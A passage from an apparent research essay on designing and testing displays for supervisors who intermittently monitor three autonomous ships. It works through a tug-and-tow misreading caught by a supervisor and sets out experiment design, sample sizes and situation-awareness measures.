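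*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) reports a user test that suggests caution about all these designs. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen, but the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and participants tended towards passive decisions. An alarm should therefore give the alternatives as much space as the ship's own plan.

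Two screens would be enough for the three ships. The left one always shows the first look, with the ships in a fixed order and a chart beside each row. Selecting a ship opens it on the right screen, which displays the ship's letter in large type. The catch-up view comes first, followed by the current plan and its reasons, and details open beside them. An alarm replaces whatever is on the right screen, but the supervisor can return to the previous view with one click. The supervisor can give commands only on the right screen.

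### An unexpected crossing vessel

At 3:08, on a previously empty sea, Ship A's radar detects two objects about five nautical miles off the starboard bow. Neither transmits an identification signal. Ship A is making 12 knots, and the objects are crossing its path from right to left at 6 knots, one about 1,000 metres behind the other.

By 3:12, the software predicts that Ship A will collide with the leading vessel at about 3:30. Under the collision rules, Ship A must give way because the vessel is approaching from starboard. Ship A plans to turn to starboard at 3:18 and pass between the two vessels, about 450 metres from each. The supervisor's next check is at 3:20, two minutes after the turn, so the ship raises an alarm.

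The supervisor is on the telephone to a port when the chime sounds. The right screen opens with a large "A", an orange border and a six-minute countdown, much like Porathe's display. Below that, the information follows van de Merwe's order:

- Decision: "Turn to starboard at 3:18. Pass between two vessels, 450 metres from each."
- Analysis: "Two motor vessels crossing from starboard. Ship A must give way."
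- Input: "Radar only. No identification signals."

The radar tracks and a camera picture appear beside the text. The supervisor notices that the two objects have kept the same speed, course and distance apart since 3:08. In the camera picture, the leading one is a tug and the other is a low barge. The tug is towing the barge, and a cable runs across the gap that Ship A intends to sail through.

A supervisor who read only the decision would probably have let the turn go ahead, since 450 metres is a reasonable clearance. The analysis mistakenly treats a tug and its tow as two independent vessels. The tracks and the camera picture reveal this error because they do not depend on the analysis.

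At 3:14, the supervisor selects "Pass behind both vessels", which adds less than two minutes to the voyage. The chart shows the new route before the command goes out, and the screen marks the command as received once Ship A confirms it. The log records the ship's original plan and the supervisor's change so that a debrief can address the mistake. The right screen then lists anything else that has happened on the three ships since 3:00.

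If nobody had answered, Ship A would have turned at 3:18 and headed for the cable. No display can make that fallback safe, so when two unidentified objects move as if connected, the ship's fallback should be to pass behind both.

### Testing people who leave

A small trial should come first, to find faults such as tiny text before they spoil an expensive experiment. The main test could put licensed navigators in charge of three simulated ships for three hours. They would also prepare voyage plans in another room, and researchers would score those plans.

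Participants would leave at random times and stay away for either 3 or 45 minutes, also chosen at random. They would not know in advance how long they would be away, since people who expect to be back soon may keep the ships in mind while they work. The ships would keep sailing while participants were away and while they read the screens.

Fixed absences make the comparison fair because everyone misses the same events. However, they can't show whether a good display helps supervisors choose better times to look. A second session should therefore let participants decide when to check.

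The events should include:

- routine changes that need no response, such as a small delay;
- urgent events that trigger the alarm, such as the crossing tug;
- problems the alarm misses, such as a frozen sensor;
- false alarms;
- manoeuvres that look odd but are correct.

Researchers could start with the 70 traffic situations that van de Merwe and colleagues created for their experiment. These include head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, and 12 situations with no risk of collision. Two navigators spent a day and a half checking them for realism and complexity. The situations never put the ship in conflict with more than one vessel at a time, and they leave out bad weather, technical failures and the risk of running aground. A test of the three-ship display would have to add these, along with simultaneous trouble on two ships.

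Recordings of real voyages would be more realistic. *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026) describes an experiment that uses such recordings, in which a captain wearing an eye tracker monitors four vessels. However, participants cannot change a recorded voyage, so a replay can test whether they notice a problem but not whether their response would solve it.

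The test needs many more problems than a real shift would bring. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a fall in late detections from 30 to 15 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 120 problems for each display, or 60 sessions if each session contained two problems that the alarm missed. The true number would be higher, because results from the same person tend to resemble one another. Problems this frequent also keep people more alert than they would be at work, so the test will probably underestimate how often supervisors miss problems.

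### What to measure

A detection is late if the participant identifies the problem when the remedy can no longer work. The researchers should report separate figures for problems that did and did not trigger the alarm, because a good alarm could otherwise hide a poor catch-up view.

The first correct action used to measure resumption lag may be a decision to leave the ships alone. Some participants will never respond correctly, and if researchers drop those cases, a display that helps only a few people respond quickly will look excellent. Researchers should therefore report how many people responded correctly within each minute.

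The test should record separately how often participants overrule a sound plan and how often they let a dangerous one go ahead. Brandsæter and Madsen (2024) tested whether people intervene if, and only if, they need to. Seven navigators each supervised an autonomous ship in eight scenarios taken from real traffic at a Norwegian ferry crossing. They did well in simple traffic, where the system's decisions were easy to interpret, but less well in complex traffic. Because performance also varied considerably between navigators, each participant should use more than one display, in an order that varies from person to person, so that a few skilled people do not make one display look better than it is.

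To measure calibrated trust, researchers can ask supervisors how likely each of the ship's plans is to be safe. A supervisor who answers 90 per cent for each of 20 plans, of which 15 are safe, trusts the ship 15 percentage points too much. A supervisor who answers 75 per cent every time is right on average but isn't distinguishing safe plans from dangerous ones, so researchers should also compare the average answers for safe and dangerous plans.

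Finally, comparing the voyage plans with ones that the same people prepared without any ships to supervise would show how much supervision interfered with their planning. This matters because a display could prevent every late detection by keeping people at the screen, which would turn intermittent supervision into continuous watching.

### Why awareness scores are not enough

Many of the experiments on transparency measured situation awareness, which is easier to test than safety but a weak substitute for it. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance. Squaring that correlation shows that awareness scores accounted for roughly 7 per cent of the variation in performance. The plausible range for a single result was −0.15 to 0.60. A display that improves awareness may therefore do little for safety.

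An earlier synthesis by Endsley reported a much stronger link. According to Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Endsley's synthesis averaged only results that were statistically significant or close to it. In their reanalysis of 38 of the same papers, this filter excluded half of the 241 results and raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.46. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also found a moderate positive link.

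Imprecise measurement may explain part of the weak correlation. If the awareness and performance scores each had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 means no random error, a true correlation of 0.43 would appear as 0.26. Even a correlation of 0.43 would leave more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained, and a company choosing a display has to rely on the imprecise scores.

The two best-known measures also have faults. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that SAGAT, which freezes the simulation and asks questions, has the strongest evidence behind it. But that evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews, and SAGAT's results depend on how well researchers choose the questions. The freeze and the questions may also change what people know by prompting them to recall things they would not otherwise have thought about. Studies suggest that freezes do not harm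 performance or add to workload, but it is still unclear whether they alter awareness.

This matters more in a test of returning supervisors. A participant who has to answer a question about Ship B's stops will look for stops on the next visit, whatever the display shows. Freezing the simulation just after the supervisor returns would also add a second interruption to the one under study. Researchers should therefore use SAGAT in separate sessions and exclude those sessions from the resumption lag figures.

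SART's self-ratings mainly reflect confidence, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness*. A supervisor who never learned of Ship B's emergency stop has no reason to give a low rating. The ratings are still useful alongside SAGAT, because high ratings with wrong SAGAT answers would show that a display makes people feel better informed than they are.

### Separating reasons from a change log

A full display might beat a plain one because it explains the ship's plans or because it lists what the supervisor missed. To separate these effects, researchers need four versions: one with neither addition, one with reasons, one with a change log and one with both. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

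| Display | Important past events missed | Dangerous plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 40% |
| Reasons only | 46% | 24% |
| Change log only | 14% | 38% |
| Both | 10% | 12% |

In this example, the log reduces missed events by 36 percentage points whether or not the display gives reasons. Reasons reduce the acceptance of dangerous plans by 16 points without the log and by 26 points with it, which would suggest that the log gives supervisors something to check the reasons against. An experiment that compared only the first and last rows could not separate the effects of the log and the reasons or show how they interact.

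The log and the reasons can be compared fairly only if neither contains the other. An entry such as "Stopped for a fishing boat" gives a reason as well as an event, so in the log-only version it should read "Stopped, 2:15 to 2:25". The reasons should cover only the ship's current plan. The two versions without a log must also leave out the "Since 2:00" column from the first look, and the two without reasons must leave out the analysis from the alarm. The log and the reasons should be about the same length, so that neither does better because it gives people more to read.

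For comparison, some participants should stay at the screens throughout. If the log helps only those who left, it works by helping them catch up. If reasons help both groups equally, their value does not depend on absence, and the experiments on people who never left are a better guide to intermittent supervision than they seem.

Testing whether reasons work better with a log takes about four times as many participants as measuring an average effect of the same size. A company that can't afford that many can still estimate the average effect of each addition. If reasons add little once supervisors have the log, the company can move the reasons to the detailed view, which would shorten every check.
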